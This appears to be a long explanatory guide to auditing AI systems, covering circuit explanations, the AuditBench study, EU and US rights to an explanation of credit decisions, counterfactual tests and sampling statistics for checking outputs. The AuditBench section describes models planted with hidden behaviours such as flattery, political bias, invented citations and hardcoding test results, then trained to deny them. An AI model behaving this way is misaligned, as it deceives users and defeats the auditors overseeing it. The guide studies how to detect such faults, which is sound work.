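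When two units in a network back each other up, removing either one alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. Large networks have such backups, and other parts can make up for one that has been removed. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

Keeping one unit and disabling the other is no better, because either A or B alone reproduces every decision. Two research teams could publish different circuits, each with a perfect score, and preferring the smaller circuit wouldn't help because they are the same size.

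Switching on a unit that would normally be off distinguishes between the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an application whose postcode is not on the list.

| Explanation | With A forced on | With B forced on |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Flag | No flag |
| Only B matters | No flag | Flag |
| Either is enough | Flag | Flag |
| What the network does | Flag | Flag |

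In a real network, the auditor doesn't know in advance which units to test, and a backup pathway may operate only on some inputs. A vendor may say it has removed a postcode's influence by deleting the part of the network that detected it. The auditor can check that from outside by changing only the postcode on some applications and comparing the results, which tests every pathway at once.

### A checklist for circuits

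In June 2026, Lan and colleagues published a ten-item checklist for claims that a small circuit performs a task. They tried it on a toy explanation of how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

| Does the explanation give clear evidence of this? | Toy example |
|---|---|
| It claims a minimal or sparse circuit | Yes |
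| The circuit is enough to produce the behaviour | Yes |
| The behaviour needs the circuit | Yes |
| The circuit is small | Yes |
| The result holds on held-out or shifted data | Yes |
| The examples are not hand-picked | Yes |
| Interventions confirm the causal claim | Yes |
| The method fails on null models, as it should | Yes |
| The result repeats across random seeds | No |
| The researchers explored ties when removing components | No |

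The item about ties concerns a common way of finding a small circuit, in which software starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the component that matters least. When two components tie, the software has to choose one arbitrarily, and removing the other might lead to a different final circuit. In the loan model above, that choice would determine whether the published circuit contained A or B. The toy explanation could therefore pass eight items and still be one of several equally good explanations.

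The checklist tool is seriously limited because it never examines the network itself. A language model reads the written explanation and marks whether it contains evidence for each item. An author who knows the list can write an explanation to satisfy it, and the heart-attack study could have earned most of the same marks, since its flaw was in the choice of score. Lan and colleagues say that guidelines like these shouldn't serve as definitive proof of correctness. An auditor can make better use of the list by asking for the data and code behind each "yes" and rerunning a few of the analyses.

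### Do the tools help an investigator?

A tool could pass all these checks and still be of little use to its user. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this with 56 versions of a Llama model. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations on AI safety when asked for sources. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. They report that models trained on documents admitted the behaviour in about 51% of tests before training with the stronger of these methods and about 2% afterwards.

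The investigator was an automated agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. In each set-up, the agent made 16 attempts at each of the 56 models.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
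|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| An adjustment to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools requires examining the inside of the network, but they need control over how text enters the model. A commercial service may not give its customers that control, so an outside auditor might have to ask for it.

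Five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession. On models given the stronger training, the tools lowered average success by three or four points. Activation oracles did relatively well, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little.

The 58% also depends heavily on the mix of models. Continuing raw text worked more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a commercial product resembles, so a vendor's success with a tool on one kind of test model is weak evidence that the tool will work on another kind.

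Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the investigator and had a language model judge whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the investigator, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the reason is that the investigator underused its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have given the model raw text to continue, it never did. Models adjusted for honesty also often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. In other runs it had the right evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator responded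 by asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The tools also had successes. For example, one model was subtly hostile to AI regulation, and the investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, because it could use features about AI governance to decide what to ask. An activation oracle raised the count to 14, and two of the tools that used a helper model raised it to 15. Without these comparisons, the sparse autoencoder would have looked very successful.

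A stronger investigator might use the tools better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. But behaviours planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than faults that develop by accident, which would make these models easier to investigate than real ones. The task is, however, harder than most audits of an explanation, because the investigator had to discover an unknown behaviour, while an auditor given a vendor's explanation already has a specific claim to test.

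A buyer can use the method on a small scale. The vendor trains a test copy of the loan model to penalise certain postcodes, without telling the buyer's staff what it has changed. Some of the staff then look for the fault with the explanation tool, and others look without it. If both groups find it equally often, the tool has not helped. Lan and colleagues likewise recommend trying a method on networks whose mechanism is already known, and mention a public collection of 86 small networks made for this purpose.

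### What the laboratories say about their own tools

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both lowered their ambitions for explaining their models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand a network's mechanisms by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. As of December 2026, the team prioritizes work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

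Neither team has given up on examining models' internals. Lindsey argues that the need to do so is growing because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As this trend continues, tests of a model's stated reasons will reveal less.

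To monitor its models, Anthropic already uses tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He is writing about catching misbehaviour, and a tool could be adequate for that but not for explaining why a customer didn't get a loan, or vice versa. But Anthropic has full access to its own models and a research team devoted to the problem. If a company builds a product on somebody else's model and says it can read the true reason for each decision from the network's activity, it is claiming more than Anthropic does and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

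## What a person affected by a decision must be told

A person who is denied a loan can't run a hint test or look inside the network. She has to rely on what the lender tells her, and EU and US law set a minimum for what the lender must disclose.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit rating from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK that information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019.

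The company had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit. The profile behind the refusal apparently showed the opposite. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the 2019 ruling, decided that the company had told her enough. CK challenged this decision in Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to disclose.

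Scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the regulation explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, in the preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" requires the description to be faithful, so a plausible account of how such scores usually work would not be enough. If CK's real profile differed from the score she received, the company had to explain the difference.

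An expert appointed in Vienna wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, the ranges of data that are assigned the same value, and a year of scores from the same calculation, so that she could check the answer. The CJEU was more concerned with whether she could understand the explanation, and held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complicated system doesn't excuse a company from explaining. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

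A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria had a law that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow this. In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade body for credit agencies about the judgment.

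CK can therefore get an explanation she understands without the material she would need to verify it. A regulator or court can demand that material, and an auditor working for either could test the explanation against it.

### Which decisions the law covers

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can't avoid it just by having an employee sign off on the decision. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), requires a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the CJEU held that a German credit agency itself makes an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on its score. A language model's recommendation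 might count in the same way if loan officers almost always follow it, although that case concerned a numerical score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with AI's help. It applies to anyone affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness and some used in hiring and education. The organisation that used the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives the person that right. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, presume that this includes explaining why the system produced a particular output for that person. Verma,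 Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that the Act doesn't specify techniques for making systems explainable to auditors.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, in a section on remedies, so it may have kept its original date. But a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Until a court settles the point, it would be safer to answer requests for an explanation.

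US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender needn't explain how or why each counted against her.

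The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 warning that lenders using complex algorithms still owe applicants specific reasons. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's status before relying on it. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so the withdrawals didn't change it. In Britain, the ICO, the data protection regulator, asks for an audit trail of the key decision points in *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, but that page has been under review since Parliament changed the law in June 2025.

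### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a lender gives a language model an applicant's file. The model writes a summary and recommends refusal, and a loan officer refuses the loan. The lender's written rule is to refuse if loan repayments would take more than 40% of monthly income. According to the summary, the applicant earns €2,400 a month and would have to repay €1,020, which is 42.5%. The file also records two missed card payments, and a landlord's letter mentions that she has moved three times in two years.

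| Explanation | What the applicant reads | Evidence that it is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rationale | "Your missed payments suggest a high risk." | Removing the missed payments changes the recommendation, and removing facts that the rationale leaves out does not |
| The cited passages | The two lines of her card statement that record the missed payments | The lines say what the summary claims, and removing them changes the recommendation |
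| A counterfactual | "Without the three moves, the system would probably have recommended approval." | Repeated runs with and without the moves, and control runs with an irrelevant line removed |
| The written rule and the officer's reasons | "Repayments would take 42.5% of your income. Our limit is 40%." | The figures match the file, and records show that the officer applied the rule |

The lender can easily produce a rationale from the model, but such rationales often omit what changed the model's answer. The cited lines show that the applicant missed two payments, which she already knew, but not that the payments affected the recommendation. A lender that sends her the rationale or the cited lines without testing them can't claim to have described the principles actually applied.

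The first three explanations are about the recommendation, while the fourth is about the decision, provided that the officer really made it. A record showing that the officer worked out the 42.5% before seeing the recommendation would be good evidence that the officer did. An auditor can also give officers some test files with the recommendation reversed. If they follow the recommendation either way, it is in effect the decision, and their written reasons are rationalizations after the fact. Agreement with every genuine recommendation is weaker evidence of this, because the recommendations may all have been right.

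If the officer did apply the rule, arithmetic gives an exact counterfactual. The applicant would have passed with €150 more income or €60 less in repayments a month. She can also find a mistake, such as the summary leaving out €240 a month in child benefit, which the lender's rule counts as income. If so, her income is €2,640, repayments would take 38.6% of it, and the rule gives no ground for refusal. An explanation about missed payments would not have led her to the error, even if it had described the model's recommendation perfectly.

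*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with the general point that an accurate explanation isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision. It adds that a person in India may be reading the explanation in a second language on a basic phone.

A lender could make the fourth explanation easier to verify by using the model only to find the figures in the file and basing the decision on the written rule. The auditor would then have to check only the figures and the sum. If the lender also wants the model's judgement, it needs a way to find out what influenced that judgement.

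### Finding the line that changed the recommendation

Goethals and colleagues adapted counterfactual explanations to language models. Because the answer to an unchanged prompt can vary, their method compares rates:

1. Run the original prompt many times and score the outputs. For a loan, the score could be the share of runs that recommend refusal.
2. Set a threshold that would count as a change, such as 50%.
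3. Replace one word or sentence with underscores, run the prompt the same number of times and score it again. Repeat this for each word or sentence.
4. Report every piece whose removal takes the score below the threshold. Then try combinations of the other pieces, starting with the smallest, and keep a combination only if no part of it is enough alone.

Suppose that the model recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs on the original file (95% interval 83% to 94%), in 88 with the missed payments hidden, and in 20 with the three moves hidden (13% to 29%). Chance can't explain the drop from 90 to 20. The moves affected the recommendation, and the model's rationale about missed payments was misleading. The same file also had about a one in ten chance of a favourable recommendation. If that chance had been one in two, luck would have been the most accurate explanation of the recommendation.

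Goethals and colleagues tested the method on two small open models. They ran each prompt ten times for political leaning and sentiment, and 100 times for toxic language, which was rare. In one test, the model OLMo continued the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". A classifier labelled the text right-leaning in eight of ten runs. Hiding "Trump" lowered the count to zero, and hiding "to" lowered it to one. An explanation that attributes the result to the word "to" may correctly describe the test, but it does not help a reader. Hiding any of five different words had almost the same effect, so the underscores that replaced them may have disrupted the model's output.

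An auditor can check for this by hiding an irrelevant line or replacing text. Changing "three moves" to "one move" keeps the file realistic and is closer to the variation in personal data that the CJEU had in mind.

Ten runs are also too few for a file with many lines. If a model recommends refusal 60% of the time, there is about a 17% chance that fewer than half of ten runs will recommend it. In a file of 20 lines, about three would therefore look like explanations even if none of the lines mattered. The auditor should use new runs to retest any line the search finds.

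The words the method found carried over to new cases. Headlines containing many of the 20 words it most often identified produced right-leaning text 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for randomly chosen headlines. Replacing those words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%. But Goethals and colleagues did not study language models that make decisions, for example by screening CVs, and left this to future work. The method also finds nothing when a model recommends refusal whatever the file contains. The cause would then be the model or its standing instructions, so the auditor would have to vary those instead.

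### Can an explanation be both complete and short?

A mathematical result from May 2026 seems to threaten the whole idea of a right to an explanation. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four conditions can't all hold at once:

- The AI works in an environment where the relation between inputs and correct outputs is complex.
- The AI performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation, which requires it to be short.
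- The explanation is completely faithful, which means that a fixed program could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone wished.

For a single input *x* and output *y*, the proof gives

> −log *Q*(*y* | *x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*) + *c*

*Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the AI gives output *y*, so the first term is small when the AI predicts the right output well. |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation, and *L* is the maximum length of the computer code for one character. *C*(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

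Anyone with a completely faithful explanation of an AI could calculate how probable each output is, and use short codes for the probable ones. The explanation and the code for an output *y* would together form a program that produces *y*, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program. If the right outputs are complex, meaning that even the shortest programs that produce them are long, and the AI assigns them high probability, then their codes are short and the explanation has to be long. A model's weights explain its behaviour completely in this sense. But Suzuki and Wang calculate that even a small model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, contains 28 billion bits, and a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion a year.

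The theorem allows a short explanation of a decision such as a refusal because the output is so simple. A very short program can print "refuse", so *C* is tiny. Limiting the legal duty to one decision would not be enough by itself, since the inequality applies to each input separately. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, "For this file, the system recommends refusal 90% of the time and approval 10% of the time" would be completely faithful. It would also be useless to the applicant, because the theorem is about describing what a system does, and the applicant wants to know which facts made the difference.

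The limit applies again if the lender promises more. The model's summary is a long and complex output, and Suzuki and Wang note that their proof also covers internal states if those states count as part of the output. So a vendor that offers a short, complete account of everything that happened in the network as it read the file is probably promising something impossible.

The law doesn't require a full account of what the system did. The CJEU requires a concise explanation, Article 86 the main elements, and Regulation B the principal reasons. An explanation can meet all three standards while leaving out most of what the system did, provided that what it includes is accurate. The theorem doesn't limit how accurate a partial explanation can be, a question Suzuki and Wang leave to later work. They conclude that regulators should assume that explanations of AI are never completely faithful.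 That assumption is sensible for systems that write open-ended text, but the proof doesn't establish it for a yes-or-no recommendation.

A lender also couldn't use the inequality to show that its own system can't be explained, because nobody can calculate the complexity of a real lending environment in practice. Under the CJEU's ruling, a lender that did prove its system was complex would still have to give the applicant an explanation.

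## Choosing how many outputs to check and counting the hours

Auditing citations or explanations requires someone to read a sample of outputs, and the time this takes depends largely on the claimed error rate. One reviewer can test a claimed rate below 1% in a few days but would need years to test one below 1 in 100,000.

### The rule of three

If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent outputs all have no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for a small *p* gives *p* ≈ 2.996/*n*.

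To show that a rate is below 1%, an auditor therefore needs 300 error-free checks. If each check takes five minutes, that is 25 hours. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the rate Pieces advertised for severe errors, the auditor needs about 300,000 error-free checks, or 25,000 hours, which is roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person.

The rule gives a one-sided limit, which only sets an upper bound on the error rate. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/*n*, so a contract should specify which limit applies. Finding errors increases the number of checks needed. The one-sided limit is 4.74/*n* with one error and 6.30/*n* with two, so promising a rate below 1% would require 474 or 630 checks.

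A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the promised limit, 300 outputs will all be clean only 22% of the time. If it is 0.1%, they will all be clean 74% of the time. Calculating these chances before the audit is called power analysis. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, recommends it for choosing the number of test items. The guidance covers automated tests of models and does not settle what evaluators with few resources should prioritize. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces the agency's draft on the same kind of test. The draft was open for comment until March 2026. An auditor who checks citations by hand can use the same principles but has to choose the numbers.

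### How long one check takes

Five minutes is only an assumption, and measured times differ widely. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) timed people verifying claims in summaries of news stories. They took 31 seconds per claim when the citation pointed to a whole passage, 14 when it pointed to a shorter span of text, and 9 with Guan's own system, which links each claim to the words it came from. A vendor that cites precisely therefore makes its product much faster to audit.

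Checking takes longer when reviewers have to find the evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), annotators received an average of nine candidate web pages per claim. Three people labelled each of the 1,913 claims, which took 294 person-hours in total. That is about three minutes per label, or nine minutes per claim. Each claim cost $7.50 to label.

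Clinical material takes even longer to check. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, people took an average of ten minutes to grade a summary of several clinical documents, while an automated judge took 22 seconds. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds just to read one simulated patient record. Their reading times ranged from 1 minute 25 seconds to 20 minutes, and a real hospital record may be much longer than a simulated one.

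| What one check involves | Time | 300 checks | 300,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim against a cited passage | 31 seconds | 2.6 hours | 2,600 hours |
| One claim against several candidate pages | 3 minutes | 15 hours | 15,000 hours |
| The assumption used here | 5 minutes | 25 hours | 25,000 hours |
| One clinical summary | 10 minutes | 50 hours | 50,000 hours |

These hours are for one reviewer, so having two people label everything doubles them. The auditor should time a pilot of perhaps 20 checks and multiply the mean time, not the median, by the number of planned checks, because a few very long records can take up much of the total. Annotators also speed up with practice. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) allows for this by comparing each person's time with their own time on a baseline task. Times from an older product may be too low for a newer one. Princeton CITP's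 *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that newer models put more citations in each legal document and draw on less familiar cases, which can take longer to verify.

### Letting a judge choose what people read

An automated judge can save reviewers' time by sorting the outputs before anyone reads them. Suppose a judge screens 10,000 statements and flags 1,000 as unsupported. Reviewers then check a random 200 of the flagged statements and a random 200 of the rest.

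| Group | Statements | Checked | Unsupported in the sample | Estimated total unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 600 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 200 | 2 (1%) | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | | 690 (6.9%) |

The reviewers found 122 unsupported statements among 400, but 30.5% would be a badly wrong estimate because half of the sample came from the flagged tenth. Each group's rate has to count in proportion to the group's size. The same goes for the uncertainty. If *w* is a group's share of all statements, *p* its unsupported rate and *n* the number checked, then

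> variance = sum over the groups of *w*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

The flagged group contributes 0.1² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200, or 0.000012, to the variance. The unflagged group contributes 0.9² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 200, or 0.000040. The standard error is the square root of the total, 0.72 percentage points, and a margin of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate gives an interval of about 5.5% to 8.3%.

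A simple random sample of 400 would have given a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 points. Matching the precision of the two-stage design would take about 1,230 random checks, or 103 hours instead of 33.

Human labels determine both rates here, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Correcting a judge's flags with its measured error rates is riskier. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Even under idealised assumptions, the correction would have needed fewer human labels than a plain random sample in only six of the 56 pairings.

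The unflagged group contributes about 77% of the variance, although only two of the unsupported statements came from it. Each of those two represents 45 in the full collection, while each one in the flagged sample represents five. A third unsupported statement in the unflagged sample would have raised the estimate from 690 to 735.

The usual calculation is also rough when there are only two errors. For the unflagged group alone, it gives a range of −0.4% to 2.4%, even though an error rate can't be negative. Wilson intervals are more reliable with small counts, and combining them puts the overall error rate between about 5.9% and 9.3%. A buyer with a limit of 9% would accept the system using the usual interval but would be undecided using the combined Wilson interval.

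Moving more checks to the unflagged group narrows the margin slightly at best. *TS-Neyman* (2026) defines the textbook rule, Neyman allocation, as sampling each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. Here that means checking about 141 flagged and 259 unflagged statements, which narrows the margin from 1.41 to 1.36 points. Sampling in proportion to size alone, with 40 flagged and 360 unflagged, widens it to 1.8 points.

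But the auditor doesn't know these rates in advance. If the judge had missed more, so that 4% of the unflagged statements were unsupported, the proportional split would have been more precise than the equal one. In real data, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that human labels sometimes varied even where the judge's scores were confident, and sampling less there then increased the error. They suggest sorting outputs into groups by judge score, sampling in proportion to group size and weighting the human averages. With ten groups, adding the best fixed statistical correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%.

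The proportional design is a safe default for a judge nobody has tested on the product. Once a pilot shows that the judge separates good statements from bad ones, the equal split is reasonable.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a way to plan the number of human labels when the judge labels everything and people check a random subset. If *N*\* human labels would be enough without a judge, then the design needs at least

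> *N*\* × (1 − *R*²)

where *R* is the correlation between the judge's and people's labels. With an *R*² of 0.7, the precision of 200 human labels takes at least 60. It takes about 65 if the judge labels 2,000 outputs. With an *R*² of 0.1, it takes at least 180, so the judge saves almost nothing. The auditor has to estimate *R*² from a pilot, and an optimistic pilot will make the sample too small.

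### When 400 checks are worth fewer

All of these calculations assume that the checks are independent. Statements from the same answer usually aren't, because if the system fetched the wrong document, everything it wrote from that document may be unsupported. A common approximation is

> effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of statements per answer and *r* is the correlation between them. If 400 statements come from 40 answers with ten statements each, and *r* is 0.2, they are worth about 143 independent checks.

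The loss can be larger. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

Khan and Bhuyan handled this by resampling whole questions, since one question could yield up to seven claims. They drew questions at random with replacement 2,000 times, recalculated the result each time, and took the middle 95% of results as the interval. This method fails when the sample contains no errors, because every redraw is also error-free. A cautious auditor can then count answers instead of statements. For 300 error-free statements from 30 answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate of 1% if the statements are independent, but 10% if the statements in each answer are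 either all right or all wrong.

Drawing one statement from each of 300 answers avoids the problem, though reviewers have to read more answers. Statements in long answers are then less likely to be selected, so the auditor should weight each sampled statement by the number of statements in its answer.

Rerunning a prompt also adds less precision than running a new one. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Running each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. In this case, 1,000 outputs from 200 prompts run five times each give about as much precision as 430 prompts run once.

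That holds if the buyer wants to know about future questions. If the buyer cares only about those 200, perhaps because staff always ask the same ones, repeated runs are the right way to reduce the uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance from February 2026, calls the first target generalized accuracy and the second benchmark accuracy, and advises evaluators to state which one they are estimating.

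Reviewers' mistakes matter most when the claimed error rate is very low. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark one good summary in 1,000 as containing a severe error. In 300,000 checks they would raise about 300 false alarms, while a system that just met a claim of 1 severe error in 100,000 summaries would produce three real errors. A second reviewer can recheck 300 reports in 25 hours, so the false alarms are manageable.

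Missed errors are harder to handle because nobody knows which of the remaining summaries to reread. If reviewers catch only 80% of severe errors, a clean sample has to grow from 300,000 to 375,000 summaries to support the same claim. An auditor can estimate the catch rate by slipping summaries with known errors into the reviewers' work.

Ordinary claims have the same problem on a smaller scale. When two more annotators relabelled 50 of Niwa and colleagues' claims, all the labels agreed on 94% of them. Disagreement on 6% is tolerable for measuring a rate of 20%, but too much for measuring a rate of 1%. In the two-stage example, a second person should recheck the two unflagged errors first, because removing one would lower the estimate by 45 statements.

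### Stopping early

Deciding whether to continue checking based on what has been found so far can bias the result. For example, reviewers who have found nothing after 200 checks will want to stop, while a vendor whose product has just failed will want them to continue. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of checks is fixed beforehand.

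A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% breaks a promise of less than 1%, but it has about a 5% chance of producing 300 clean outputs. If the auditor, after finding an error, extends the sample to 474 checks and then to 630, and passes the system whenever the limit falls below 1%, the chance of wrongly passing it rises to about 9%.

If the plan was to pass the system only after 300 checks without an error, the auditor can stop at the first error, because the system has already failed. But if that error came on the 20th check, the auditor can't report an error rate of 5%, because ending the sample at an error inflates the estimated rate.

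A confidence sequence allows the auditor to look at the results after every check and stop at any point. It is a series of intervals and, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true rate. Each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval for the same number of checks. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) constructs a confidence sequence for audits in which a judge labels every output and people check a random selection.

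Reviewers can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that applies this rule to repeated tests of models. In nine trials, it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method requires checking documents in random order, because reviewers who began with the easiest ones would stop with an overly favorable result.

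Precision is a poor guide to when to stop checking if the observed rate is near zero. After 50 checks that find no errors, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, although the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%. Pilditch's software multiplies the width by five when the measured rate falls below 1%, so that the test continues. Pilditch was concerned with rare successes at dangerous tasks, but the same caution suits rare errors.

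How many checks an auditor can save depends on how close the true rate is to the limit. According to *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), the number of checks needed grows roughly with the inverse square of that gap. If the promise is that at most 5% of citations are unsupported, an auditor using an ordinary confidence interval can refute it after about 140 checks when 10% of the sampled citations are unsupported, but needs about 2,200 when 6% are.

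Changing where to sample as results arrive can make confidence intervals less reliable. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used early labels to decide which groups to check more heavily, their estimates improved for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 88% to 94% of the time. An auditor who wants a trustworthy interval should fix the allocation before the main sample or use a method designed for adaptive sampling.

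### Checking more where an error would do harm

An auditor who checks a simple random sample spends most of the hours on statements that hardly matter. Suppose 500 of 10,000 statements in a set of medical answers give a dose. A random sample of 400 would include about 20 doses, too few to draw firm conclusions about the doses. The auditor could instead check 200 doses and 200 other statements.

If reviewers find ten errors among the doses and four among the rest, each dose error represents 2.5 statements and each other error represents 47.5. The estimated total is 10 × 2.5 + 4 × 47.5, or 215, which is 2.15% of all statements. Dividing the 14 errors by the 400 checks would ignore these weights and give 3.5%. *TS-Neyman* names the Horvitz–Thompson estimator as a standard method for such unequal sampling. It weights each checked item by one divided by its chance of selection.

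The auditor should also report the dose rate separately, as 5% with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 9%. A hospital would probably care about it more than about the overall 2.15%. Splitting the checks this way makes the overall rate less precise, since only 200 checks cover the other 9,500 statements.

The judge's flags are a poor substitute for this extra sampling. Only a quarter of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' data answered the user's question directly, and all six models they tested verified those claims less accurately than the supplementary ones. If a product's judge has the same weakness, its misses will be concentrated in the statements that readers act on. Reviewers in a two-stage audit should therefore draw a separate sample of unflagged statements that give a dose, a deadline or a direct answer.

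## Auditing against a deadline

Checking 300 citations at five minutes each takes about 25 hours, and a launch date or contract deadline often leaves less time than that. The problem differs for an outside evaluator who gets a model days before its release, a buyer or regulator who tests a product while the vendor keeps updating it, and a professional who has to use an answer today.

### Days or weeks before a release

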